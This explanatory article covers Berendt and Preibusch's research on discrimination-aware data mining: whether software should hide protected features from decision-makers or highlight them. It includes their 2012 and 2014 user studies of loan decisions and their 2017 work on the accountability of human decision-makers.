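# Bettina Berendt and Sören Preibusch on discrimination-aware data mining: whether to hide protected features from decision-makers or show them

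## Two ways for software to counter discrimination: hiding protected features or showing them

Discrimination-aware data mining is a branch of computer science that deals with unfair treatment in decisions people make with the help of software. Data mining means finding patterns in large data sets, such as rules that link the features of loan applicants to later defaults. Banks, insurers and employers use these patterns to tell good risks from bad ones. Some patterns involve features that decisions must not be based on, such as gender, age, nationality or marital status. Researchers adapt data mining to detect discrimination in past decisions or avoid causing it in new ones.

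Bettina Berendt of KU Leuven in Belgium and Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, asked when software meant to counter discrimination should hide protected features from its users and when it should show and highlight them. In *Exploring Discrimination* (2012), they distinguished the two approaches and tried out a tool of the second kind on a small group of users. They made the full argument in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (2014), where they also compared the approaches in an experiment with 215 people. In *Toward Accountable Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2017), they turned to the human decision-maker and how that person can account for a decision.

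Berendt and Preibusch use "data mining" broadly, to include preparing the data and putting the results to use. The screen a bank clerk sees is therefore part of the system, and it makes sense to ask whether that screen leads to fairer decisions.

### From old loans to rules for new ones

A bank can look for lending rules in its records of past loans. Each record lists the applicant's features (age, job, savings, the purpose of the loan) and the loan's outcome. A rule-mining program searches the records for combinations of features that often accompany a certain outcome and expresses each as an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has no known savings, then the borrower defaults." A rule's support is the share of all records that match both the "if" part and the "then" part. Its confidence is the share of the records matching the "if" part that also match the "then" part. If 200 of 1,000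 past borrowers had no known savings and 36 of those 200 defaulted, the rule has a support of 3.6% and a confidence of 18%.

Up to this point the rule only describes the past. It becomes a prescription when the bank applies it to the next applicant. According to Berendt and Preibusch, the bank then assumes that the features in the rule predict default, that future applicants come from the same population as past ones, and that turning away people with those features will therefore reduce defaults. In the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic discrimination* (2020), Berendt later described decision algorithms learned from data as "born descriptive". An algorithm that classifies women as earning less than men may reflect a biased world without being biased itself, but it becomes biased if an employer uses it to propose salaries.

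Protected features end up in mined rules for at least two reasons. One is prejudice in the records. If employers have been refusing certain jobs to pregnant women, the program will find a strong association between pregnancy and refusal. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, warned that it may then turn an old malpractice into a general rule. The other reason is that, even without prejudice, a protected feature can correlate with something relevant that the decision-maker cannot observe. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagined a bank that wants to know, but cannot observe, whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity will make the bank's risk model more accurate. Lending on that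 basis may be profitable, but it is illegal. More careful record-keeping would not remove the problem, because the correlation is real.

All decision rules distinguish between people, which is why banks want them. Only distinctions on forbidden grounds are objectionable. Berendt and Preibusch treat discrimination as a property of decisions, so a statistical imbalance is not in itself discrimination. For example, refusing a woman a job because she is a woman is discrimination, but the fact that more men than women hold senior management jobs may or may not result from discriminatory decisions. A mined pattern can therefore be a reason to suspect discrimination, but establishing the cause takes more than the statistics of data mining.

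### How a program flags a discriminatory rule

Lawyers call discrimination direct when someone is treated worse because of a protected feature. It is indirect when the decision rests on a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with membership of a protected group, so that the group still fares worse. The standard example of indirect discrimination is redlining. From the 1930s, surveyors in American cities marked supposedly insecure neighbourhoods in red on maps, and people living there paid more for loans or were refused them. The red areas were mostly black neighbourhoods. In *Is hiding fair?*, Berendt (2021) explains the legal definitions in plain language for computer scientists. Neither kind of discrimination requires intention, but an organisation that can show a good reason for its policy has a defence against a charge of indirect discrimination.

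The method that gave the field its name came from three researchers in Pisa. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, defined what it means for a mined rule to be discriminatory. Their test compares the confidence of a rule that contains a protected feature with the confidence of the same rule without it. They call the ratio the extended lift:

extended lift = confidence(protected feature and context → outcome) ÷ confidence(context → outcome)

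In the longer version of the paper, Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate it with New York. Suppose 25% of the city's applicants in the records received a bad credit rating, but 75% of the black applicants did. Adding race to the rule triples its confidence, so the extended lift is 3. The analyst decides beforehand what ratio is too high, and the program flags every rule that reaches that threshold, including this one if the threshold is 3.

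The same example shows that deleting the race column can leave a heavy burden on black residents, which an auditor can still prove by using census data. Suppose the records omit race but contain a rule that 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood get a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of the people there are black. Out of every 100 such applicants, then, five have a good rating and 80 are black. Even if all five were black, 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 94%, would have a bad rating. That is at least 3.7 times the rate of 25% in the city as a whole.

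Results from real data need more careful interpretation. Ruggieri and colleagues used the German credit data set, 1,000 records of bank customers with good or bad ratings. Among customers with no known savings, women who were not single had a bad rating 27% of the time, against about 18% for the whole group, a lift of 1.52. Among those who wanted to buy a used car, women over 52 who were not single had a bad rating every time, against 16.5% overall, a lift of 6.06. However, the support for that second rule was 0.3%, which is only three people. Averages can miss discrimination against small groups, but chance also produces extreme ratios in groups that small. The three Pisa researchers later assessed statistical significance in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009). The number of rules is also a problem. Even when the researchers ignored every combination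 found in fewer than 1% of the records, the program extracted 1.45 million rules containing a potentially discriminatory feature, and after a threshold on the lift is applied, somebody has to decide what to do with the rules that exceed it.

### The case for hiding

Most researchers in the field chose to remove discriminatory patterns. Berendt and Preibusch call this approach "constraint-oriented" because it treats the ban on discrimination as a constraint on an otherwise ordinary search for useful rules. Programmers can impose the constraint before, during or after the mining. Kamiran and Calders changed the data beforehand: they altered the recorded outcome of some past cases, gave records different weights, or duplicated some and dropped others, until group membership and outcome were no longer correlated. The Pisa researchers' 2009 method corrects the confidence of discriminatory rules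 after the program has found them.

Hiding protected features makes most sense where everyone agrees on which grounds are forbidden. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. If a loan decision must not depend on any of these, a bank clerk has no use for a rule that mentions them, and seeing one may do harm. People tend to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A clerk who reads on the screen that foreign applicants default more often may be influenced by it, deliberately or not, even after being told to ignore nationality. Hiding the rule prevents this. Berendt and Preibusch cite evidence from other fields that reviewers who do not know the name of a scientific paper's author, and recruiters who do not know an applicant's gender, may make less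 biased choices and end up with better publications and shortlists.

Hiding also appeals to engineers because they can measure its success without recruiting users. They can count the bad rules that the program removed, the bad rules it missed, and the "ghost rules" that appear only in the altered data. They can also compare groups, as Kamiran and Calders do by subtracting one group's rate of success from the other's. In their toy table of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women succeed, a gap of 40 percentage points, which the altered data should reduce. Accuracy usually falls too, since the bank gives up rules that did predict defaults, but the law requires the bank to give them up. None of these scores measures the clerk's decisions, which can be bad even when the tool is free of bad rules, so Berendt and Preibusch wanted evaluations of hiding to measure the quality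 of those decisions as well.

The most common objection to hiding a protected feature is that it does not work, because other features stand in for the missing one. *digital redlining* (2015), a researcher's blog post, describes a bank that may not use age in its credit model and so deletes the age variable, while the remaining inputs still correlate with age. Berendt calls this "stupid" hiding. The program learns to predict from the correlated inputs, nothing of substance changes, and the unfairness becomes harder to detect. For example, the Austrian employment service's system for predicting jobseekers' chances recorded care duties only for women, so deleting gender from its data would still leave a feature that only women can have.

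Proxies are a reason to hide features more thoroughly, but they don't refute the hiding approach in general. Its advocates knew about redlining from the start. Pedreschi and colleagues treated it as part of the problem in 2008, and Kamiran and Calders used as an experimental baseline a method that removes both the protected feature and the features most correlated with it. Berendt and Preibusch emphasize other objections, which apply even to a program that finds and removes every proxy for every feature on its list.

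### The case for showing

Their own proposal, the exploratory approach, also searches for patterns that use protected features, but it flags them for the user and lets the user look for new ones. A list of forbidden features covers only the kinds of discrimination that somebody has already recognised. Berendt and Preibusch give the example of working mothers. Citing Cordelia Fine's book *Delusions of Gender*, they write that overt discrimination against women in general seems to have declined, while discrimination against mothers increasingly appears to be a problem. A program that looks for stand-ins for gender will probably miss this. Fathers are parents too, so parenthood hardly predicts gender. The pattern appears only when someone examines the women among the parents as a separate group and adds a new feature, "mother", to the data. A hiding tool can then guard against it like any other.

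The example is a stronger argument against filtering than against the detection methods from Pisa, which do search combinations of features. If equal numbers of mothers and fathers apply to a firm, and it turns down 60% of the mothers and 20% of the fathers, its rejection rate for parents is 40%. Adding "female" to the rule raises the rate to 60%, an extended lift of 1.5, which the program would flag if its threshold were low enough. But the records must still contain gender, and a person must see the flagged rule and recognise a social pattern in it. If the software deletes the rule as one more violation involving gender, without showing it to anyone, nobody learns how the firm treats mothers.

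Recognising the pattern takes judgement that statistics cannot provide. Berendt and Preibusch note that a lack of job experience might carry the same statistical risk of rejection as parenthood, yet few people would accept inexperience as a ground for complaint. The people affected, employers and lawmakers have to negotiate which features deserve protection.

Another reason to keep protected features visible is that the law is rarely a simple list of what is forbidden. Berendt and Preibusch use European rules on gender as their example. Maternity protection treats women and men differently because their situations are not comparable, and equal treatment could be discrimination in this case. Single-sex sports clubs and shelters for abused women are lawful because they serve a legitimate aim by proportionate means. An agency casting models for men's fashion may consider only men. States, sellers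 of goods and services, and employers are subject to different rules, so the same distinction can be lawful for one and unlawful for another. A multinational company that installs the same program in all its offices also faces different laws in different countries.

These boundaries also change. The EU's Gender Directive of 2004 let member states allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if sound statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck that provision down, with effect from 21 December 2012, although the accident statistics for male and female drivers had not changed. If a program uses a fixed list of permitted and forbidden features, someone must notice when the list is out of date. Berendt and Preibusch argue that seeing a feature can remind the analyst to think before discarding a rule as illegitimate.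 They add that deciding whether a distinction is legally discriminatory generally takes a legal expert. This makes their argument a better reason to show the features to specialists than to a clerk at a counter.

Banning insurers from using sex can also shift discrimination to other data. It gives them more reason to use sensor data on how people eat, exercise and drive. Customers can control only some of this behaviour, and where they can't, much the same people may go on paying more. A tool that only checks for sex and its known proxies can pass such a tariff, while one built for exploration gives an investigator a chance to see who pays more.

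Berendt and Preibusch's remaining argument concerns disparities that seem to have an innocent explanation. Suppose a bank rejects more women than men, but part of the gap disappears among applicants with similar savings. Some designers of hiding methods attribute that part to legitimate grounds such as "no known savings" and count only the rest as discrimination. Berendt and Preibusch acknowledge that this can protect a bank from an unfair accusation. But low savings, little schooling, membership of an ethnic minority and being a woman often occur together, an overlap that social scientists call intersectionality. "Explaining away" the part of the gap that goes with savings hides this overlap. Dividing the gap this way may be a fair way to judge the bank's conduct but a poor way to understand why certain people keep being refused. An exploratory tool would show the whole pattern, and its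 users could argue about who is responsible for which part.

### Matching the approach to the user

Berendt and Preibusch still call hiding, the standard approach, "useful and necessary" and present their own approach as its complement. In practice, the two depend on each other. Exploration turns up a new kind of disadvantage, people debate whether it is unjust, and if they conclude that it is, the feature is added to the list that hiding tools enforce.

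The two approaches also suit different people. Hiding suits people who make decisions, such as a bank clerk with a loan application, for whom a forbidden pattern is at best a distraction. Showing suits people who monitor others' decisions and need to see the protected features to do so. Berendt and Preibusch have in mind anti-discrimination agencies and enforcement authorities, judges who rule on complaints, lawyers and social workers who represent the people affected, and researchers and activists. The choice depends on a person's task rather than their institution. A bank's internal auditors, for example, are also monitors and need to see the features that should be hidden from its clerks.

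A tool for clerks should hide the forbidden patterns and lead to correct decisions, while a tool for monitors should make the patterns stand out, prompt further inspection and lead to useful action. These requirements assume that hiding a feature on the screen also keeps it out of the user's mind, and that highlighting it helps a monitor without encouraging the thoughts it warns against. Berendt and Preibusch tested this pairing of tools and users in a 2014 experiment.

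Combining the two approaches creates a conflict over whether to record protected features. The surest way to hide nationality from a clerk is never to record it, but then auditors can't see it either and may be unable to find indirect discrimination. Berendt and Preibusch suggest that a system might show different information to different users, so that an auditor could see a feature hidden from the clerk, but they leave the design of such a system to others.

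## The 2012 and 2014 user studies: which approach helped whom

The first exploratory tool that Berendt and Preibusch tested on users was DCUBE-GUI, which Bo Gao and Berendt had described in the proceedings of Benelearn (2011), a Belgian-Dutch machine learning conference. It visualizes rules mined with DCUBE, a program from the Pisa researchers. DCUBE stores its rules in a database, and users have to write queries to retrieve them, which shuts out most people without technical training. Even an expert gets a list of hundreds of rules and can hardly tell from it which features recur often or appear together.

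DCUBE-GUI shows each feature as a bubble whose size reflects how many rules contain it. One view colours protected features red and the rest blue. Another colours each feature by how discriminatory the rules containing it are on average, using a rainbow scale with red for the worst. Gao and Berendt loaded the tool with 1,062 rules from the German credit data. In each rule, people with a certain protected feature were more than 2.6 times as likely to have a bad rating as similar people without it. "Foreign worker" and "woman who is not single" had very big bubbles, but only in yellow or green. "Employed for less than a year", which is not a protected feature, had a smaller bubble near the red end of the scale. Gao and Berendt concluded that the bank often turned down members of disadvantaged groups who also had little work experience.

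### The 2012 study: advising a loan applicant

Gao and Berendt left the question of what users could do with such pictures to later work. Berendt and Preibusch studied it in 2012 with 20 people who had no special expertise, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Each participant played a social worker whose client wanted a loan. In nine scenarios, the participant read about the client and the loan, looked at a screenshot of DCUBE-GUI and chose the best recommendation from a list. A good recommendation steered the client away from the most serious risk factors and made use of any favourable ones. The researchers took broad protected groups, such as foreign workers, as given. They wanted to know whether users would notice a further feature that made matters worse, such as being young as well as foreign. They used screenshots instead of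 the working program to keep the task simple.

Participants readily identified the favourable and unfavourable factors and used them to make the right recommendations. Their comments showed that many considered the client's age, family or business as well as risk scores. Some also commented on the ethics of the people in the scenarios.

In their 2014 article, Berendt and Preibusch list four limits of this study. The answers were clear-cut by design, and participants did not have to justify them. The study tested only one tool, so it could show that people understood DCUBE-GUI but not that they would have done worse with another display. All participants took the role of someone helping a person at risk of discrimination, and none had to make or monitor loan decisions. The sample was also small.

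### The 2014 experiment

The second study addressed most of these points, though its questions were again designed to have clear-cut answers. Its 215 participants were all in the United States and again came from Mechanical Turk. They earned $6, plus up to $1.50 for good performance. Their median age was 31. About a quarter had worked with data mining or statistics and about a quarter with financial information. Some had done both, so 36% had at least one of the two kinds of experience. Nearly three quarters had applied for a loan, and half of those had been refused one.

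Berendt and Preibusch randomly assigned participants to one of two settings. In the bank setting, participants acted as clerks and decided whether to grant a loan. In the agency setting, they acted as employees of an anti-discrimination agency and judged whether the bank was likely to grant it. Within each setting, each participant used one of three tools. The unmodified tool showed all rules alike, the exploratory tool marked rules containing a protected feature in red, and the hiding tool showed only rules without protected features. This produced six groups of 32 to 41 people.

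The researchers expected both discrimination-aware tools to lead to more correct decisions, and more accurate reasons for them, than the unmodified tool. They also expected hiding to work better for the clerks and the exploratory approach to work better for the agency's observers.

Everyone began with three practice tasks and saw the correct decision after each. The first explained how to read a rule, and the second how to weigh several rules against each other. The third introduced the ban on discrimination by gender, age, nationality or marital status. Participants then completed six assessed tasks without feedback.

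Each assessed task started with a short description of an applicant and the loan, containing nine legitimate features and three protected ones. Below it, the tool displayed four rules as bars, two for granting the loan and two against. Each rule combined two features, and the length of its bar showed the rule's certainty. Participants had to leave out any rule that used a protected feature, average the certainties of the remaining rules on each side, and choose the side with the higher average.

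An invented example shows how this worked. Suppose that a married woman of 37 wants to borrow money for a holiday, and the exploratory tool shows these rules:

| Rule | Speaks for | Certainty | Protected feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is married and has savings | yes | 0.80 | marital status |
| Owns a car and has had the same job for five years | yes | 0.50 | none |
| Is over 30 and wants the money for a holiday | no | 0.50 | age |
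| Rents her home and will repay over more than 30 months | no | 0.60 | none |

The favourable rules average 0.65 and the unfavourable ones 0.55, so using all four rules leads to a yes. But the first and third rules use protected features. Without them, the favourable figure is 0.50 and the unfavourable one 0.60, so the correct decision is no. Berendt and Preibusch chose the certainties so that leaving out the forbidden rules reversed the decision in every assessed task. Anyone who averaged all the bars in the exploratory or the unmodified tool would therefore get all six tasks wrong.

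The hiding tool still displayed four bars with the same certainties, but it replaced the protected features with legitimate ones. In the example, "is married and has savings" might become "has a telephone and has savings". All four rules then count, and the correct decision is yes.

After the decision, participants rated each of 12 possible reasons as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. The list included the eight features from the rules, and four of the 12 reasons were protected features. At least one reason did not apply to the applicant.

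### Decisions: both tools helped, in both settings

Participants using either the hiding tool or the exploratory tool made significantly more correct decisions than those using the unmodified tool. In the agency setting, for example, users of the hiding tool got 184 of 240 decisions right (76.7%), an average of 4.6 out of six tasks per person. Berendt and Preibusch called a result significant only if its p-value was below .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time.

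Participants did not take longer to make better decisions. More than half believed they had answered correctly, but this belief correlated only weakly with the number of correct decisions (0.26).

The setting did not significantly affect decisions, either alone or in combination with the tool. The study therefore found no significant support for the expected match between approach and user, in which clerks decide better with the hiding tool and observers with the exploratory one.

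The comparison between the exploratory and the unmodified tool is the cleanest in the experiment because only the red marking differed. Both groups had the same instructions, saw the same rules and had to reach the same answers. All participants knew they must not use age or nationality, but those who saw the forbidden rules in red were better at leaving them out. A bank that shows its clerks every rule and relies on a written policy against discrimination could improve their decisions by marking the forbidden rules in red.

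The hiding tool's success is less surprising. Its users had no forbidden rules to leave out, so they could correctly rely on every bar. Hiding is meant to make this possible, but as a result their score mainly reflects how well they could average numbers.

### Stated reasons: where the setting mattered

Berendt and Preibusch scored the reasons in two ways, because a clerk should avoid using protected features, whereas a monitor needs to detect their use. In the first scoring, a reason counts as correct if it is a legitimate feature of the applicant, appears in a rule the participant may use, and has the right rating. Rating any protected feature as favourable or unfavourable counts as discriminatory. In the second scoring, every feature in the rules counts as correct if the participant rates it in the direction the rule gives, even if it is protected. For example, a monitor who wants to show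 that a bank held an applicant's age against her has to notice the rule about age.

| Measure | Bank setting | Agency setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Hiding and exploratory tools both better than unmodified | Hiding and exploratory tools both better than unmodified |
| Reasons, scored for avoidance | Hiding best, then exploratory, then unmodified | No significant difference between hiding and exploratory; both better than unmodified |
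| Reasons, scored for detection | Hiding best, then exploratory, then unmodified | Exploratory better than unmodified; its lead over hiding near-significant |

Clerks gave the most accurate reasons with the hiding tool under either scoring method, as the researchers had expected. Some of the tool's users still named protected features that it had not shown them in any rule.

The evidence for the agency is weaker. The exploratory tool did better than the hiding tool on detection, but the p-value of .02 missed Berendt and Preibusch's threshold of .01. They called this near-significant and still concluded that the results supported their hypothesis, although the claim that monitors do better with flagged features than with hidden ones depends on this comparison. The tools' effect on the reasons did differ significantly between the two settings.

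The result also depends on how answers are scored. Suppose an observer sees the rule about being over 30 marked in red and rates age as unfavourable. This answer counts as discriminatory under the avoidance scoring but as correct under the detection scoring. Detection scoring makes sense if observers were trying to spot forbidden rules, either to advise the bank against them or to expose the bank. Some comments show that participants saw themselves as advisers to the bank, while the watchdog role is the researchers' own suggestion. But one participant explained, "Anything that contributed in the RED I marked irrelevant," because the law required it. This person had plainly noticed the forbidden rules but would still lose points for detection.

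The clerks' results have a related problem. With the hiding tool, all eight features in the rules were legitimate, so a user could rate eight of the 12 reasons correctly under either scoring method. With the exploratory tool, a user who obeyed the ban could rate only four correctly, because a protected feature also ruled out the legitimate feature beside it. The published definitions suggest that the scores are shares of all 12 ratings. If so, part of the hiding tool's lead among clerks comes from the way the tasks were built. This problem doesn't affect the exploratory tool's lead over the unmodified one, since both used the same rules.

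The statistics may also look stronger than they are. Berendt and Preibusch treated about 15,500 ratings as separate observations and found no sign that these depended on one another, but the ratings came from only 215 people, who each gave 72. A person who tends to mark everything as irrelevant affects 72 data points, so a result with a p-value of .02 might not stay significant if such habits were accounted for.

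The optional comments are a further hint in favour of showing protected features. Users of the exploratory tool wrote about four each, compared with fewer than three among users of the other two tools, though the researchers did not test this difference for significance. The difference fits their idea that visible protected features make people stop and think, but a red bar may simply have given participants more to comment on.

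### Limits of the design

The participants who played clerks in the experiment were lay people. Berendt and Preibusch point out that real decision-makers are hard to recruit and harder to follow through their long-term routines, and that researchers who evaluate decision support in medicine also start in the laboratory. Using lay people matters less for testing whether red bars are easier to spot than for predicting how a bank would behave. A real clerk has targets, a manager and perhaps years of experience with borrowers who did not repay, while the participants had at most $1.50 to lose and clear instructions not to discriminate. The experiment therefore tested whether people told to ignore certain features manage to do so, and it provides little evidence about people who would rather use them.

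The tool was fictitious. The researchers combined the features in its rules at random so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one algorithm and the three displays would differ only in how they treated protected features. Some participants complained that the rules were unrealistic. More seriously, the neutral features did not systematically stand in for protected ones, the way a neighbourhood can stand in for race. The hiding tool therefore in effect removed all discrimination, and the experiment could not show how clerks would fare with a real tool that lets indirect discrimination through.

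The ban was also simpler than the law. It covered four features and allowed no exceptions, whereas the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its European counterparts allow some. Berendt and Preibusch wanted a clear task that lay people could manage without legal expertise, and they wanted to test the definition of discrimination that existing software used. However, they had argued for showing protected features partly because the law is not a fixed list. Hiding should work best under a ban without exceptions, so the experiment left out the cases in which seeing a feature might have helped most.

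Another weakness, which Berendt and Preibusch do not discuss, is that the correct answers differed between the tools. Because leaving out the forbidden rules always reversed the decision, the correct answer was "yes" in two of the six tasks for the hiding tool and in four of the six for the exploratory tool. A participant who approved every loan would score 33% with the hiding tool and 67% with the exploratory tool. If people tended to approve loans, the exploratory tool would look better than it was, and if they tended to refuse them, the hiding tool would. Using three loans to approve and three to refuse for every tool would have avoided this problem. The lack of a significant difference between the two tools on decisions is therefore not good evidence that they work equally well.

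The agency's task was also ambiguous. Observers had to predict what a bank would do, and the researchers counted the lawful decision as correct. An observer who suspected the bank of using every rule, including the forbidden ones, would predict the opposite and be marked wrong. Berendt and Preibusch knew that observers had to make assumptions about which tool the bank used, whether it acted ethically and whether their own job was to advise it or to catch it discriminating. They kept the task close to the clerks' because nobody had studied such tools in an agency before and each extra variation would have required more groups. The agency setting therefore tested monitoring only in part, since participants judged one application at a time, while real monitors look for patterns across many decisions that a bank has already made.

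In both studies, participants looked at fixed pictures, so they could not explore the data or build a new feature such as "mother". Berendt and Preibusch wanted to keep the displays comparable and the mental effort low, and they noted that the field had many algorithms but few finished interactive tools. They regard the 2012 study as evidence that the exploratory approach can help people detect new forms of discrimination. But in that study the researchers chose the screenshots and made the patterns in them clear-cut, so participants were recognising a disadvantage that someone else had already found.

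## Why the human decision-maker must be studied too: the 2017 article

In the 2014 experiment, the clerks with the hiding tool never saw a rule about anyone's gender, age, nationality or marital status. Depending on the task, one to five of the 37 people in this group (3 to 14%) still gave at least one of these protected features as a reason, rating it favourable or unfavourable to the loan. Some people in the other five groups did the same. Berendt and Preibusch concluded that hiding protected features may improve decisions without eliminating discrimination.

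Berendt and Preibusch treated this evidence with caution. They had posed the matter as an open question instead of a hypothesis, the numbers were small, and they ran no significance tests. They also warned against concluding that any participant was sexist or ageist. They were interested in how a display, or the situation around it, brings a protected feature to mind.

### Where the forbidden reasons came from

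The hiding tool removed protected features from the rules but not from the description of the applicant, so a clerk could still read that the applicant was 37. The checklist of possible reasons also included four protected features. With all three tools, three of these appeared in the description, and the fourth appeared in neither the description nor the rules. With the two tools that didn't hide protected features, two of the three in the description also appeared in the rules.

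More than half of the protected features that users of those two tools picked came from the rules, whereas random picking would have given half. Berendt and Preibusch saw this as a possible sign of availability bias, which hiding features is meant to prevent. A feature that someone has read twice, the second time beside a bar, is easier to recall than one mentioned once. If this explanation is right, the exploratory tool may make users think of the features it warns them about.

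A simpler explanation, however, is that participants copied the tool's verdicts onto the checklist and forgot the ban. They would then also have favoured features from the rules, because the rules indicated whether each feature counted for or against the loan. The red marking does not seem to have done harm overall, since users of the exploratory tool gave more accurate reasons than users of the unmodified one.

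Hiding a rule also doesn't prevent other things from reminding people of a protected feature. Berendt and Preibusch imagine a company announcing that it now uses a "discrimination-safe" tool, and the announcement may make employees think of gender or age. They gave every participant a similar reminder by stating the ban in the instructions before the assessed tasks began.

Participants named features that appeared in neither the description nor the rules, possibly because they inferred them from stereotypes. For example, some seem to have assumed that applicants with children were married. A clerk can infer a protected feature from a permitted one in this way even if every rule about marriage has been deleted, much as an algorithm can learn race from a neighbourhood.

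Alternatively, the checklist may have suggested the idea to participants. In a similar effect, called the Moses illusion, most people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Someone who reads "is married" in a list of possible reasons may likewise assume that the applicant is married. The experiment would then have created part of what it measured, and a real clerk without a checklist might never have thought of marriage. Berendt and Preibusch suggested that later studies let people give their own answers, so that they have to recall reasons instead of recognising them.

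The participants' comments suggest that some misunderstood the ban. Some thought of discrimination as a matter of nationality and gender and overlooked age and marital status. Others recognised it only when it hurt the applicant they were assessing. If a rule counts being married in an applicant's favour, using it disadvantages unmarried applicants, who are not present to object. Consistent with this, participants rated a protected feature as irrelevant 80% of the time when a rule counted it against the applicant, and 75% of the time when a rule counted it in the applicant's favour. The gap is small, and the researchers did not test it. One participant settled for less discrimination instead of none, and "dropped the -.67 number a little bit" because that rule counted being female against the applicant.

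Training might correct such misunderstandings. Fewer participants seem to have named protected features after the feedback on the last practice task. But every group received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice alone. Training may also help less with a clerk who assumes that parents are married, because that clerk may know the rule and not notice the assumption.

### Discrimination by people and software together

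In *Toward Accountable Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, Berendt and Preibusch argue that formal methods for removing discrimination from data mining cannot solve the problem alone, because discrimination typically arises from human and machine reasoning combined. In the 2014 study, for example, the software supplied the rules and the clerks interpreted them, sometimes inferring something that was in no rule. Only a test of clerks using the software would capture both their contribution and the display's influence on them.

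In the article's subtitle, Berendt and Preibusch call for keeping the human "in the loop" and "under the looking glass". A human in the loop makes or reviews the decision that software supports. Keeping that person under the looking glass means studying how they reason instead of assuming that their involvement makes the decision fair.

The comments from 2014 show why a bank might want a person involved. One participant would have asked for a business plan before approving a business loan. Another noted that the applicant owned a car, which could serve as collateral. A practice task had encouraged this kind of reasoning by telling participants that they need not follow the statistics blindly and should use their judgement. But people fill gaps in the data with stereotypes as well as sensible questions, and Berendt and Preibusch found that assumptions about collateral, jobs and repayment sometimes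 kept participants from noticing discrimination.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the directive before it, gives people certain rights when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing. Citing the 2017 article, Berendt later wrote that this clause had not had much effect. Berendt also questioned its assumption that any human involvement helps, since the machine's output influences the person too. The 2014 clerks raise a different worry, that a person can bring in a forbidden reason the machine had left out.

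Berendt also cites the 2017 article on how data science represents people as sets of characteristics instead of individuals who can act. The 2014 experiment presented applicants this way. Each was a list of twelve features, and none could explain a gap in employment or offer a guarantor. Studying the clerk's reasoning does not by itself give applicants a say in the decision.

The 2017 article draws on a large experiment in which participants assessed whether a loan "should or would be granted" and reported their reasoning. These questions match the tasks given to clerks ("should") and observers ("would") in the 2014 article. The 2017 abstract does not mention the earlier experiment, but the tasks match so closely that Berendt and Preibusch were probably reanalysing the same data. The two articles should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

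### Being able to show that a decision was fair

Berendt and Preibusch use this analysis to derive strategies of "data protection by design", which means building legal safeguards into a system from the start. The strategies are meant to make decisions discrimination-aware and accountable, and they combine measures involving algorithms, human behaviour and the user interface. We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, describes their purpose in its summary of *Toward Accountable Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* as supporting reflection and avoiding unconscious bias. The 2014 experiment had already included a measure of each kind by removing forbidden rules, giving people feedback on a practice decision and colouring bars red.

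The legal basis is the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and which applied from May 2018. The principle requires an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to comply with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. The organisation must also assess serious risks before it starts processing the data (Article 35) and design its systems accordingly (Article 25).

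The regulation's connection to discrimination is looser. Berendt points out that it mentions discriminatory effects explicitly only in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. Recital 71 calls on organisations that profile people to prevent such effects by using appropriate statistical procedures and technical and organisational measures. Organisational measures are relevant here because they extend beyond the algorithm to the way people work with it.

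A bank that has to demonstrate compliance can use a hiding tool to prove that its clerks saw no forbidden rules, but it needs some record of a clerk's reasons to prove how the clerk reached a decision. In 2014 Berendt and Preibusch had already suggested that exploratory tools could make an institution's decisions easier to understand, both for the people who make or monitor them and for citizens in general. They added that such tools would have to respect data privacy and the institution's intellectual property.

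### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

People may decide for one reason and afterwards give another, so the reasons they record may be rationalisations. This could have happened in the 2014 experiment, because participants decided first and rated the reasons afterwards, and neither answer restricted the other. A participant could average all four bars, including the forbidden ones, and then rate age as irrelevant because the instructions required it. Another could leave age out of the calculation and still rate it as unfavourable because a rule had presented it that way.

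Berendt and Preibusch use "discriminatory motivation" as a technical term for a protected feature that a participant rated as relevant, and say that it implies nothing about the person's psychological motives. The figure of 3 to 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many clerks discriminated. It could be too low, because people who know about a ban have a reason to hide breaking it, or too high, if the checklist suggested reasons that played no part in the decision.

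With the exploratory and unmodified tools, the decisions partially check the clerks' stated reasons, because using the forbidden rules led to the wrong answer in every assessed task. A wrong answer with a list of reasons that cites no forbidden rule would suggest a rationalisation or an arithmetic mistake. The hiding tool allows no such check, because its rules do not predict what a clerk who is swayed by the applicant's age will decide. A better test would give two groups of clerks the same application with different ages and compare how often each group grants the loan. A difference would reveal the influence of age even if no clerk admitted it. The 2014 data cannot show this, because all groups read the same descriptions.

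Stated reasons are useful for accountability even if they don't accurately describe how the clerk reached the decision. A supervisor can check whether a reason is true of the applicant, whether the law permits it and whether it supports the decision. If a clerk gives "married" as a reason when the file doesn't record marital status, the reason fails the first two checks, and the bank can correct the mistake before it harms the applicant.

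These checks will not catch a clerk who rejects foreign applicants for having no savings but overlooks a lack of savings in others. Each stated reason is true and lawful, so the discrimination is visible only when someone compares many of the clerk's decisions by nationality. Written reasons are therefore a poor substitute for auditors who can see applicants' nationality.

In a 2021 lecture, Berendt criticised the assumption that the risk of discrimination lies almost entirely with the decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, because it leads people to neglect discrimination that arises from procedures and structures. For example, a clerk may apply the same savings rule honestly to everyone and still turn away mostly people whose employers have underpaid them for years.

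## What later fairness research says about hiding, showing and human oversight

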